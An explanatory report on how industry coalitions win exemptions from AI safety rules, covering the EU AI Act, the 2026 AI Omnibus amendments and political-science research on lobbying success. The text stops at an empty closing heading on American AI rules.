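# Which industry coalitions win exemptions from AI safety rules, and why

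## What counts as an exemption, and which sectors have one

An exemption from an AI safety rule is a provision that frees a sector, product or kind of actor from obligations that would otherwise apply to it. Legislators grant exemptions when they write or amend a law, and sometimes later through secondary rules. Industry coalitions, meaning companies and trade associations that openly coordinate, routinely ask for them. Some industries are removed from a law's scope, while others with similar requests get a later deadline or a shorter form to fill in.

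The European Union's AI Act supplies many of the clearest examples. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Because the Act covers AI in general, a sector is exempt only if the text provides for it. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, made the first substantive amendment in July 2026. In the United States, the comparable contest has largely been over preemption, in which a federal law or order displaces state laws on the same subject.

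### How the AI Act sorts systems by risk

The Act imposes stricter duties on more dangerous systems, and the Commission's overview distinguishes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images and, since 2 December 2026, AI that makes intimate images of real people without their consent. At the next level, companies may sell high-risk systems only under a long list of conditions. Limited-risk systems carry disclosure duties; for example, an AI image generator must mark its output. The remaining systems face almost no specific duties. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, fall outside these four levels and have their own chapter.

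An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or the product that contains it. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, rating creditworthiness and various police tasks. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, and Article 6(1) makes AI high-risk under these laws only if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product that one of the laws covers, or be such a product itself, and the product must need a check by an outside body before sale. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the 2026 changes in the text of the Act, also shows an exception for Annex III uses. A system that performs only a narrow procedural task, for example, or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment, is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The exception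 never applies to a system that profiles people.

The Omnibus narrowed the product side by redefining "safety component". According to the official text on EUR-Lex, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only assists users, optimises performance, adds convenience or checks quality does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition would presumably exclude software that shortens the wait for a lift but still cover software that detects whether the doors are clear. The change is not limited to any sector, so it benefits every manufacturer under Annex I.

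For a system that does qualify, the provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) has to do the following, as Osborne Clarke's text sets out:

- run a risk management process across the system's whole life, covering foreseeable misuse as well as intended use (Article 9);
- control the quality of training and test data and look for bias in them (Article 10);
- write technical documentation before sale, and build in automatic logging (Articles 11 and 12);
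- give users instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits (Article 13);
- design the system so that a person can understand it, override it and stop it (Article 14);
- reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

The Act adds organisational requirements to these product requirements. The provider must have a documented quality management system, put the product through a conformity assessment (the formal check that it meets the requirements), affix the CE mark and keep the paperwork for ten years. If the system does not comply, the provider must correct, withdraw or recall it. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have fewer obligations. They must monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and inform workers who will be subject to it.

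### Section A and Section B of Annex I

Annex I has two sections with very different consequences. In the 2024 version, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, Section A listed twelve product laws, covering machinery, toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, personal protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. Section B listed eight transport laws, covering civil aviation, aviation security, cars and trucks, motorcycles, tractors, ships' equipment and railways.

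The high-risk duties apply directly to a Section A product, in addition to the product's own law. For AI in a surgical robot, for example, the manufacturer follows the approval procedure of the medical devices law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. The manufacturer may add the AI testing and documentation to its existing procedures, and it draws up a single technical file. But it must still meet every duty in the list above, and an authority can enforce those duties under the AI Act.

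Almost none of this applies to a Section B product. Under Article 2(2), in the version on EUR-Lex, the only provisions that apply are the classification rule, a new article under which member states may allow real-world trials, and the closing Articles 102 to 112. Several of those closing articles amend the transport laws, and they bind the Commission, not the manufacturer. For instance, when the Commission writes detailed rules under the aviation safety law, it has to take the high-risk requirements into account, while considering the sector's specific technical features and not interfering with its existing authorities. So AI in an aircraft will have to meet AI-specific requirements when aviation rules contain them. The Act sets no date for that, and the only timing given in the Omnibus recital on the subject is "in due course".

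### From proposal to law

The Commission can adjust the list of sensitive uses in Annex III by itself, within limits. Moving a product law from Section A to Section B takes new legislation, and an exemption can be added or dropped at several points in that process.

The Commission drafts the proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each settle on an amended version. Negotiators from the three institutions agree on one text in a closed negotiation called a trilogue. Parliament and Council vote on that text, their presidents sign it, and the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. For the original Act, this process took more than three years. According to the chronology on europeansources.info, the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament adopted its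 own on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached an informal deal that December. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, the Council approved it on 21 May, and the EU published it on 12 July.

The Omnibus took eight months to become law. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026 after one failed attempt (law firm Linklaters, *Omnibus Agreement*, 2026). Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, press release, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The law was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the main high-risk duties would have started.

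The title of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists two laws to be amended, the AI Act and the aviation safety regulation. The title of the final Omnibus adds the machinery regulation. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from the German occupational safety body KAN, describes this addition as a short-notice amendment that long remained contentious.

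Some relief also depends on decisions that have yet to be made, because a published law can empower the Commission to fill in details through delegated acts. These take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period, which is three months under the AI Act.

### Four kinds of relief

A full exemption removes the duties without replacing them. Defence has one under Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. Because the use must be exclusive, a company that sells the same image-recognition software to an army and to a civilian customer would have to comply with the Act for the civilian sale.

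A transfer to sector law removes a product from the Act's direct duties and leaves AI safety to the law that already governs the product. The Omnibus did this for machinery by deleting its entry from Section A and adding the machinery regulation to Section B. It went further than the transport provisions by requiring the Commission to write new health and safety requirements into the machinery regulation. These must reflect the high-risk requirements and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must also provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028, the day machinery would have come under the Act anyway. The article on deployers is not among those to be carried over, so factories that use such machines may have fewer duties than hospitals that use AI-driven devices. On paper, machine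 makers exchange one set of AI duties for a similar set under a law they know, though how similar will depend on the Commission's drafting.

A delay postpones a duty without removing it. The Omnibus gave one to everybody in the high-risk category. Systems under Annex III, which covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems in Annex I products have until 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Since sectors with strong and weak lobbies both got the postponement, it is weak evidence of which lobbies have influence. The machinery transfer is better evidence because other industries wanted the same treatment and did not get it.

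Delaying the high-risk duties can exempt some systems even after the duties take effect. Under Article 111(2), the duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. According to the Omnibus recital on this point, one unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. A manufacturer that puts a new product on sale in July 2028 could therefore keep selling it without meeting the duties until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities lose this protection on 2 August 2030.

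A lighter duty keeps the system under the Act but makes compliance cheaper. Under Article 17(4), for example, a bank or other financial institution that follows the governance rules of EU financial services law counts as having met the quality management requirement, except for the parts on risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. It must still meet every other high-risk requirement.

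### Who holds what in December 2026

The table shows the position in December 2026. Where it gives a starting date for a relief, several of the duties do not yet apply to anyone, including some that are reduced for banks and smaller companies.

| Who | Kind of relief | What it amounts to | Dates | Provision and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence and national security | Full exemption | The Act does not apply to systems with exclusively these purposes | In the Act since 1 August 2024 | Article 2(3), Osborne Clarke |
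| Scientific research | Full exemption | Covers systems and models made solely for research, and development work before release | In the Act since 1 August 2024 | Article 2(6) and 2(8), Osborne Clarke |
| Open-source AI | Full exemption for ordinary systems; partial relief for models | Ends where a system is high-risk, falls under a ban or owes disclosure | In the Act since 1 August 2024 | Article 2(12), Osborne Clarke |
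| Transport products | Transfer to sector law | The Commission takes the requirements into account in transport rules | In the Act since 1 August 2024; no deadline for the sector rules | Article 2(2) and Annex I, Section B, EUR-Lex |
| Machinery | Transfer to sector law | The Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery regulation | Since 27 July 2026; new requirements apply by 2 August 2028 | Annex I, Section B, point 21, European Union |
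| Police and migration authorities | Lighter duty | Conditional exceptions to a ban, and fewer checks on biometric matches | Ban and exceptions since 2 February 2025; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | Articles 5, 14(5) and 26(10), Osborne Clarke |
| Banks and insurers | Lighter duty | Compliance with financial governance rules counts towards the Act | Duties start on 2 December 2027 | Articles 17(4), 18(3), 19(2), 26(5) and 26(6), Osborne Clarke |
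| Smaller companies | Lighter duty | Simplified documents and quality management, lower ceilings on fines | Wider since 27 July 2026 | Articles 11, 17, 63 and 99, European Union |
| Medical devices, toys and the rest of Section A | Delay | High-risk duties still apply directly | Duties start on 2 August 2028 | Article 113, European Union |

The research exemption covers testing and development before an AI system or model goes on the market, but not trials in real-world conditions, which have their own rules.

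The open-source exemption is narrower than its place among the full exemptions suggests. A free and open-source licence exempts only systems that would have had few duties anyway, because the Act still covers high-risk systems, banned practices and systems with disclosure duties. Suppliers of open-source tools and components also do not have to sign a cooperation agreement with the makers of high-risk systems, though suppliers of general-purpose models do. The chapter on general-purpose models gives open ones some separate relief.

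Police and migration authorities have several partial exemptions. The Act bans law enforcement from using live facial recognition and similar remote identification in public places, except to search for missing persons and victims of certain crimes, avert a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious offences. National law must authorise the practice, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can request approval up to 24 hours after they start. Identification from recorded footage needs approval within 48 hours, except for the first identification of a suspect on the basis of objective facts. The Act also requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but police, border and asylum authorities can skip that step where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

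Under the articles, banks and insurers can meet some of their duties through existing financial rules. They keep their technical documentation and logs as part of the files that financial law already requires, and an institution that uses a high-risk system meets its monitoring duty by following its own governance rules. Credit scoring remains on the list of high-risk uses.

The Omnibus expanded relief for smaller companies, mostly by letting more of them qualify. It extended several of the Act's existing concessions for small and medium-sized enterprises to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown that class. Small mid-caps may now use a simplified documentation form that inspection bodies have to accept. A simplified quality management system, previously limited to the very smallest firms, is now open to all small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies. Fines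 for small mid-caps are capped at a percentage or a fixed amount, whichever is lower.

### Requests that failed in the AI Omnibus

Medical devices and toys came closest to being exempted alongside machinery. Both were candidates in the negotiations, as Linklaters noted, but the compromise exempted neither. Eleven of the twelve original entries in Section A therefore remain, including lifts, radio equipment and gas appliances, and their manufacturers will be directly subject to the AI Act from August 2028.

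Medical devices and toys did not get a transfer like the one for machinery, which would have removed the direct duties all at once, but they may still get lighter duties under a new Article 2(13). It allows the Commission to limit specific high-risk duties for a Section A product where the product's own law already gives equal or better protection, provided the overall level of protection under the Act does not fall. These duties range from risk management and data quality to human oversight and the obligations of importers. The Commission must show equivalence for each product and requirement. It must publish guidelines on avoiding duplicate work by 1 August 2027 and adopt the delegated acts that set the limits by 2 August 2027.

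Some broader requests also failed. The Commission had proposed exempting providers from registering an Annex III system in the EU database if they judge it not to be high-risk. Negotiators restored the registration duty, with fewer fields to fill in. They also denied the Commission any power to move the new deadlines, so postponing either one again would require another law.

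## The view that the larger camp wins

Machinery left Section A in 2026 while medical devices and toys stayed in it, possibly because the machinery request had stronger backing. The political scientist Heike Klüver has developed this idea into a general theory of EU lobbying, in which officials respond to the combined weight of everyone who wants the same outcome on an issue, and a single firm's size, budget or skill matters little by itself.

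In Klüver's model, interest groups supply goods that EU institutions need and get access to policymaking in return. Klüver (2013) names information, citizen support and economic power as the goods that mainly determine success, in an article in the *Journal of European Public Policy*. Exchange models like this were already common in research on interest groups. Benedetta Voltolini explains in a review of Klüver's book *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) that Klüver's addition was to total the goods across a whole side of an issue. A side includes every group with the same political goal, even if the groups have no formal link and never coordinate. Klüver calls it a "lobbying coalition", but "lobbying camp" avoids confusion with coalitions that openly coordinate.

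In this theory, a single firm has little effect on the outcome. Suppose nine groups want lighter duties for a product and three want stricter ones, and each group sends officials ten pages of useful evidence. The first camp supplies 90 of the 120 pages, or 75%. If one of its firms sends twenty pages instead, the camp's share rises to only 77%. If the camp wins, the lighter duties apply to every manufacturer of the product, including any that sent nothing.

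If the theory is right, researchers should find that larger camps win more often than smaller ones. They should also find that, among actors who want much the same thing, those with more staff or money of their own do no better than the rest.

### How researchers measure lobbying success

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews how researchers had tried to measure influence. Some use process tracing, reconstructing a single decision from documents and interviews to see what each group wanted, whom it reached and how officials reacted. They learn the case well enough to consider rival explanations, but private lobbying leaves gaps in the record, and one case is weak evidence about others. Other researchers run surveys in which groups rate their own influence or that of their peers. Surveys are simple and cover every channel of influence at once, but they measure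 perceptions, which respondents have reasons to misreport. An association may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür notes that on European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complain that business dominates, and business lobbyists complain about the power of non-governmental organisations.

Klüver uses a third approach, preference attainment, which compares the outcome of a decision with what each actor wanted. The researcher places the first proposal, the final law and every actor's preferred outcome on a scale for one specific issue. An actor has succeeded if the final law is closer to its preferred outcome than the first proposal was.

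In another invented example, legislators must decide how many AI duties lift manufacturers should meet, on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (all of them). No duties exist today, the Commission proposes 8, and the final law sets the level at 5. Twelve groups lobby. Nine want less than the proposal and three want more, so the camps make up 75% and 25% of the total. The table covers three of the twelve groups.

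| Invented actor | Wants | Distance from proposal (8) | Distance from final law (5) | Success, counted from the proposal | Distance from current law (0) | Success, counted from current law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift makers' association | 2 | 6 | 3 | +3 | 2 | −1 |
| Sensor supplier | 6 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 6 | +5 |
| Consumer group | 10 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 10 | +5 |

Measured from the proposal, the larger camp has won, as the theory predicts. But the last column shows that the association now has more duties than it wanted and more than it had before, while the consumer group has gained half of what it asked for. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) compared such measures on simulated and real data. It found that assessments of success differ depending on whether the measure takes account of the reversion point, the rule that applies if no new law passes.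 How the measure included that point made little difference.

Neither column separates influence from luck. National governments may have cut the duties from 8 to 5 because they feared the cost of inspections, without any influence from the lift industry, and the association would still score +3. Some scholars expect such coincidences to cancel out over many cases, and others check rival explanations one by one, but Dür considers it difficult to exclude them all. Conversely, if the law would have ended at 3 without the consumer group's campaign, the group had influence despite its score of −3. Counting all issues equally can also mislead researchers. In Dür's example, a group that wins on only 20% of its issues may look weak, but it should count as quite influential if those were the issues it cared about most. A machine maker who lost every general argument about the AI Act but got machinery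 out of Section A would be a similar case.

A harder problem is that much influence comes before the proposal. The Commission may have considered a 10 for lifts and published an 8 after a few calls from manufacturers. A study that measures influence from the proposal onward would miss the effect of those calls. Officials can also anticipate resistance without any calls, and Dür thinks the Commission probably does this with farm lobbies when it considers reforming agricultural policy. And when lobbyists persuade the Commission to drop an idea, there is no proposal to include in the sample.

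For *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, Frederik Stevens studied this early stage by interviewing 37 Commission officials and 148 interest group representatives about 56 EU policy issues, and by analysing 818 media articles. Stevens found that citizen groups had more influence than business over what reached the EU's agenda and what stayed off it, but adds that business may regain the upper hand now that deregulation and simplification rank high on that agenda. The AI Omnibus came out of the same drive to simplify. Counting industry's wins only from the Commission's November 2025 proposal would therefore miss whatever companies had already won by getting the proposal written.

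### How Klüver placed thousands of texts on a scale

Measuring preference attainment requires a position for every actor, and reading and coding each submission by hand limits a project to a few issues. Klüver avoided that limit by using software, and the resulting studies, published in 2011 and 2013, cover 56 EU policy issues and more than 2,500 interest groups. *The promises of quantitative text analysis in interest group research* (Klüver 2015) describes the design as the largest in scope at the time. The studies drew on the Commission's online consultations, in which anyone may comment on planned legislation. For each issue, Klüver compared the Commission's initial position, the final output and the groups' submissions.

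The software, called Wordfish, places texts by how often they use particular words. Egerod (2016), in *Poisson Scaling of Interest Group Positions from Text in EU Consultations*, sets out its model, which amounts to this:

log(expected count of a word in a text) = text effect + word effect + word weight × position of the text

The text effect accounts for differences in document length, and the word effect for how common each word is. The word weight measures how strongly a word separates the two ends of the scale. Suppose "burden" has a weight of 0.5, and two equally long texts sit at +1 and −1. The model predicts that the first will use "burden" about 2.7 times as often as the second. In practice, the software estimates the weights and positions from the word counts alone, without being told which words matter or what the scale means. It starts with rough values for both and revises each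 in turn until the fit stops improving.

After identifying the groups' positions, Klüver tested the theory in a multilevel model, a regression suited to data in which many groups lobby on the same issue. Klüver concluded, as the theory had predicted, that the information, citizen support and economic power of entire camps determine lobbying success in the EU.

The strength of this evidence depends first on the texts. The Wordfish model assumes that the main difference between documents is the side they take, but consultation responses may differ in other ways. A trade union might write about training for lift engineers and a manufacturer about testing costs, and the model could score this difference of topic as a difference of opinion. Bunea and Ibenskas (2015), in *Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups*, checked the method on a consultation about carbon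 dioxide emissions from cars. They found only limited agreement between positions from text analysis and those from qualitative coding, and the differences were large enough to change the findings about which groups had succeeded. Klüver replied that none of their objections prevents scholars from using the method successfully.

Egerod tested when the Wordfish software works, using 151 documents from three consultations on financial regulation. Egerod deliberately chose difficult cases, with technical questions, short documents and many kinds of author, and coded each sentence by hand as favouring more or less regulation. Egerod then ran the software repeatedly on different subsets and checked each result against the hand coding. Wordfish did well when the documents were numerous, contained enough information and came from similar kinds of author. A consultation on AI safety would easily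 attract enough documents, but the contributors would probably be too varied, ranging from chip makers to children's charities.

Egerod also simulated studies that use an inaccurate measure of influence as the outcome variable, and the estimated effects shrank towards zero. Such errors are more likely to hide real effects than to create false ones. The criticism is therefore less damaging to a finding that camps matter than to a finding that a firm's own traits don't matter, because noisy data would produce the second result even if traits did matter.

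Klüver assumes that consultations capture most of the groups that lobby the EU, because submitting a response is the easiest form of access. Voltolini objects that some groups may rely on other channels and never submit a response, so they would be missing from both the positions and the camp totals. A company with regular access to national ministers might well be among them. Voltolini also doubts that the three goods are distinct, since public support and the preferences of powerful companies are information that officials want.

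In a student thesis at Lund University, *Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (2022), Loehr applied computer-assisted text analysis to the AI Act's public consultation, two years before there was a final law to compare with. In *Coalition Networks and Lobbying Success*, Gabriel Rodríguez Molina proposes to study EU laws adopted between 2019 and 2024, using newer language models to extract companies' stances on several dimensions of each law and measuring success at each stage of the procedure. This would show at which stage an actor succeeded, which a single comparison of the proposal and the final law cannot.

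### Later tests of camp size

The most direct later test, Egerod and Junk's *Competitive Lobbying in the Influence Production Process* (2022), does not depend on Wordfish. It used data on 50 policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. For each issue, Egerod and Junk calculated the share of advocates who were for and against a change in policy. They counted a camp as successful if the policy at the end of the observation period, which lasted up to four years, matched its goal. Their model also accounted for the camp's resources, cooperation among its members, public support, media and other attention to the issue, and whether the camp was defending the existing policy.

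A camp whose relative size was 25% larger, about one standard deviation, was 16 percentage points more likely to succeed, and the opposing camp's probability of success fell by about 9.5 points as a result. Camps that united more types of group also did better. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised a camp's probability of success by 12.5 points and lowered its opponent's by about 7.

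The effect on the opponent comes from an argument by the economist Gary Becker, who modelled lobbying as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If a camp grows, its opponents would like to grow too, but they may have run out of money or potential allies. Egerod and Junk expect this to be the usual situation, because an organisation cannot quickly change the number or type of its allies. A sector that wants an exemption may therefore gain nearly as much from persuading possible opponents to stay out as from recruiting supporters, since both raise its camp's share.

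These numbers are good evidence that larger camps tend to win, but weaker evidence that their size is the cause. The data are observational, as Egerod and Junk acknowledge. They argue that reverse causation is a minor problem because camp size is hard to change in the short term, but the observation period was long enough for some advocates to join a side because it already looked likely to win. Counting advocates also gives a national industry federation and a three-person charity equal weight, although the control for resources partly corrects for that.

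The result is limited evidence about exemptions because the 50 issues came from public opinion polls, so each was familiar enough to poll on. Pollsters do not ask whether the machinery regulation belongs in Section A or Section B of Annex I. Very few organisations may take a position on such a question, in which case one or two members can greatly change each camp's share.

By 2025 specialists generally accepted the collective view of lobbying. *The Logic of Brokerage*, a study of some 2,000 interest groups in seven European countries, cites Klüver among others for the point that single groups are unlikely to affect policy on their own. This point does not settle whether all members of a camp benefit equally.

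### Whether an actor's own traits matter

*Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (2015), a post on the London School of Economics' blog, reports that companies and business associations did worse overall than citizen groups when lobbying on EU legislation. The researchers interviewed Commission officials about 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010 and identified 112 contested issues, on which 1,043 advocates had lobbied. The academic version, *When and why does business lose*, adds that business can protect its interests when there is little conflict among interest groups or when the European Parliament's role is restricted.

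Klüver could answer that citizen groups do well because they bring citizen support to their camps, so the type of group partly indicates what its camp supplies. The choice of measure may also explain some of the gap. The researchers measured success against the existing law, as in the last column of the invented table. On that measure, a company content with the existing law can never score above zero, because any change takes it further from what it wants. New EU laws often regulate business more strictly, which would leave many companies in this position. With the AI Omnibus, the existing law was the 2024 AI Act and industry was asking for change, so anyone content with the Act could not score above zero. The finding that business usually does worse may therefore not hold for amendments of that kind.

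The condition about Parliament may matter more for future exemptions. The Commission may lighten the duties on Section A products through delegated acts, and Parliament can only object to these. If the pattern from 2008 to 2010 still holds, medical device manufacturers have better prospects with delegated acts than they had in the trilogue.

*Structural lobbying power* (2026) reports a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic. Larger organisations were more likely to say that policy had gone their way, even when they had lobbied little. On Covid policies, business groups and economically more important sectors also reported better results. This counts against the claim that an organisation's own size is irrelevant. It also makes the luck problem more serious, because some actors get what they want because officials favour them without being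 asked.

Even so, the result is compatible with part of Klüver's theory. Economic power is one of the goods that a camp supplies, and officials may consider a large industry's jobs and tax payments whether or not it writes to them. If they do, a count of active lobbyists understates the camp's weight, especially in sectors so important that they do not need to lobby. The survey supports this reading but does not establish it, because it relies on leaders' beliefs about their own success and a pandemic is an unusual time to make policy.

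### Which coalitions succeed inside a camp

A camp can contain several coalitions and many actors who work alone. Junk (2020), in *Synergies in lobbying*, explains that some researchers identify coalitions by shared preferences and others by observed behaviour such as joint action. Only the second method can show whether working together has any effect beyond that of sharing a preference.

Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, examined 122 active coalitions on 50 issues in the same five countries. Some consisted of one type of organisation, and others united business associations with non-governmental organisations. Members of a mixed coalition have less in common and risk their reputations by appearing together, but the coalition can signal to policymakers that different parts of society already agree.

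Whether the signal worked depended on how many other lobbyists cared about the issue, which Junk calls advocacy salience, as distinct from public and media attention. Diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than uniform ones on issues that drew many lobbyists, but diversity was associated with less success on issues that drew few. Junk argues that politicians fear a backlash when a contested decision lacks broad support, and that outside pressure gives members of a diverse coalition a reason to overcome their differences. When few lobbyists are involved, both pressures are absent and the coalition is left with only the difficulty of working together.

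A request to move one product law from one annex section to another will often attract little attention, and Junk's result suggests that manufacturers would then do best to lobby with other manufacturers. If trade unions, inspection bodies and consumer groups get involved, the manufacturers would need allies from outside the industry. Mixed coalitions should do better from the start on the general-purpose model chapter and American preemption, which drew far more lobbyists.

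It is hard to know how well the quiet-issue result would hold up in a larger sample. According to *Lobbying makes strange bedfellows* (2018), EU coalitions of business and non-business groups usually form on issues that the public cares about and the media cover. So mixed coalitions on obscure issues are probably rare, and the few that exist may be unusual, perhaps because they form when their members already expect to lose.

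American evidence supports the value of diversity. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied public comments co-signed by several organisations on nearly 350 rules that US federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions with diverse types of members, but not those of coalitions that were dominated by business or diverse only in being bipartisan. Agencies write these rules after the legislature has passed the law, so the setting is closer to the stage when an EU exemption depends on the Commission's detailed rules than to a trilogue.

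### Cooperation as a substitute for money

Junk also studied what members of a camp or coalition do together, using a survey of advocates on the 50 issues, conducted from December 2016 to May 2017. Respondents named the partners they had cooperated with and reported how much they had spent on the issue and how much influence they thought they had. Junk expected that gathering information, planning strategy and signalling a position together would raise success in much the same way as spending one's own money. The data supported this, as advocates who cooperated more actively also reported more influence. Cooperation also changed how much an advocate's own resources mattered.

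In *Success through cooperation* (2019), a summary for general readers, Junk concludes that cooperation most helps advocates with few resources. A small toy maker could share the cost of legal analysis with other members of its association, while a large manufacturer that employs lawyers in Brussels would gain less and might end up paying for everyone else. If so, joint letters and associations matter most to industries that could not afford a campaign of their own, and the richest companies can do without them.

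Junk measures success by perceived influence, so the study has the weaknesses that Dür found in surveys. People who worked hard on a joint campaign may overrate what it achieved. Differences in who joins create a bias in the opposite direction. Hanegraaff and Pritoni (2019), in *United in fear*, found that groups that fear weakness join coalitions more often. A simple comparison would then make coalitions look less useful than they are, much as comparing the health of patients with that of other people would make hospitals look harmful. This may be why some early American studies found that groups in coalitions did no better than others, or worse.

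Still, cooperation does not reliably produce influence for weak groups. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) examines comments by organisations representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor on federal rules proposed between 2004 and 2014. When these organisations lobbied for their most disadvantaged constituents, working in a coalition was not by itself associated with influence. Coalitions with diverse members and more money had more influence.

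## The view that supplying information wins

Coalitions spend much of their pooled money on information, such as legal analysis, cost estimates and test data. In Klüver's theory, information is one of three goods that make up a camp's weight. Other scholars treat it as the main good lobbyists offer, because officials must write rules for industries they do not know well. If they are right, an industry wins an exemption by explaining its products better than its opponents explain the risks.

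### Information in exchange for influence

Klüver (2012), in *Die Macht der Informationen* ("The Power of Information"), makes this argument about the EU, starting from what each side wants. Interest groups want influence over the law. The Commission wants proposals that serve its own aims and can get through the Council and Parliament. Governments and members of Parliament want policies they believe in, as long as those policies don't lose them the next election.

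None of these officials can judge a technical proposal alone. They handle many proposals at once, and in 2012 the Commission had far fewer staff than the city of Rotterdam. A member of Parliament typically had two advisers, a secretary and an intern. National governments have ministries, but these also rely on interest groups. Officials lack technical knowledge of what a rule would do in practice and political knowledge of who would support or fight it. The Commission needs the political knowledge because strong opposition from an important group can turn governments or Parliament against a proposal.

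Companies work with their own products every day, and associations hear constantly from their members. They give officials this knowledge and gain influence in return, because officials base their decisions on what they know. A lift manufacturer could influence officials without lying, by supplying accurate figures on the cost of AI testing and leaving out the accident figures. Opponents may supply those, which is why Klüver looks at each camp's share of the total information supplied rather than the amount it supplies.

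### What Klüver's data show

Klüver tested this view with the consultation data described earlier, which cover 56 Commission proposals from 2000 to 2008. Klüver measured information by counting the words in each submission, excluding contact details, quotations from the Commission's draft and common filler words, and then calculated each camp's share of the total.

A camp's share mattered both before the Commission published its proposal and in the negotiations afterwards. Each additional percentage point raised the odds of success for each member of the camp by 2.2% in the first stage and 1.8% in the second. For a group with an even chance, one extra point raises the probability of success from 50% to about 50.5%. When a camp's share rose from 25% to 50%, its members' probability of success rose by about 13 percentage points in the first stage and 10 in the second.

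The length of a group's own submission made no measurable difference. It also did not matter whether the group was a company, an association representing a section of society or a campaign for a cause.

Word counts are a crude measure of information. An official may learn more from a two-page table of test failures than from forty pages of general complaint, but the table adds far fewer words to the count. The 2012 model also does not separately measure how many members a camp has. Forty groups will nearly always write more than ten, so the effect that Klüver attributes to information could partly be an effect of camp size. Klüver's 2013 article does not remove this doubt, because it also summed citizen support and economic power over the camp, and all three sums tend to grow with membership.

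Another reason for caution is that for nine of the 42 proposals that had become law by the end of 2010, the EU institutions moved in one direction before the proposal and the opposite direction afterwards. Klüver measured information only once, from the consultation, so each camp's share of it was the same at both stages. Something else must have caused the reversals, possibly information the camps supplied later or the preferences of governments and Parliament.

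### Expert knowledge and public opinion

Klüver's word counts combine technical and political information. Flöthe (2019), in *Speaking for the People?*, separated them, using the same 50 issues in five countries as Junk's work on coalitions. The 380 advocates in the analysis reported how often they had used certain arguments and rated their own impact on an 11-point scale. Flöthe counted arguments as expert information if they concerned scientific evidence, whether a policy would work, its effect on the economy, or its fit with existing law. Arguments about public support, fairness or morality counted as information on public preferences. A manufacturer who warned that AI duties would hurt the economy would therefore be supplying expert information.

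Advocates who scored one step higher on the five-point scale for using expert information reported about one point more influence, while those who scored one step higher for using information on public preferences reported 0.4 points less. On its own, information on public preferences was associated with more influence, and the effect turned negative only after Flöthe accounted for expert information or media attention. Flöthe suggests that weaker groups use this information to make up for a lack of expertise, but that it is no substitute. Officials also have other ways to learn what voters want.

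The exchange argument implies that information should help advocates more when officials need it more. Flöthe expected expert information to help more on regulatory issues, which are often technical, and public-opinion information to help more when the advocate had the public on its side or the media were paying attention. But expert information helped about as much on other issues as on regulatory ones, and information on public preferences did not help under any of the conditions tested. The 50 issues came from opinion polls, however, so officials could look up what the public thought. On an obscure technical question, they may have more use for someone who can tell them who would object.

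Flöthe's result also seems to conflict with Klüver's, because Flöthe found that an advocate's own information had an effect and Klüver did not. The difference may come from how they measured success, since Flöthe relied on advocates' ratings of their own influence. When Flöthe used the actual policy outcome instead, the effect of expert information was still positive but statistically weak. Advocates who relied mostly on expert information had a predicted 73% chance of getting the policy they wanted, against 40% for those who relied mostly on public preferences. Flöthe advises caution because this pattern appears only after controlling for money and camp support.

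Whether a company should write its own submission depends partly on which study is right. If Klüver is right, the company can leave the writing to its association, at least as long as others on its side don't do the same.

### Who supplies evidence on American AI rules

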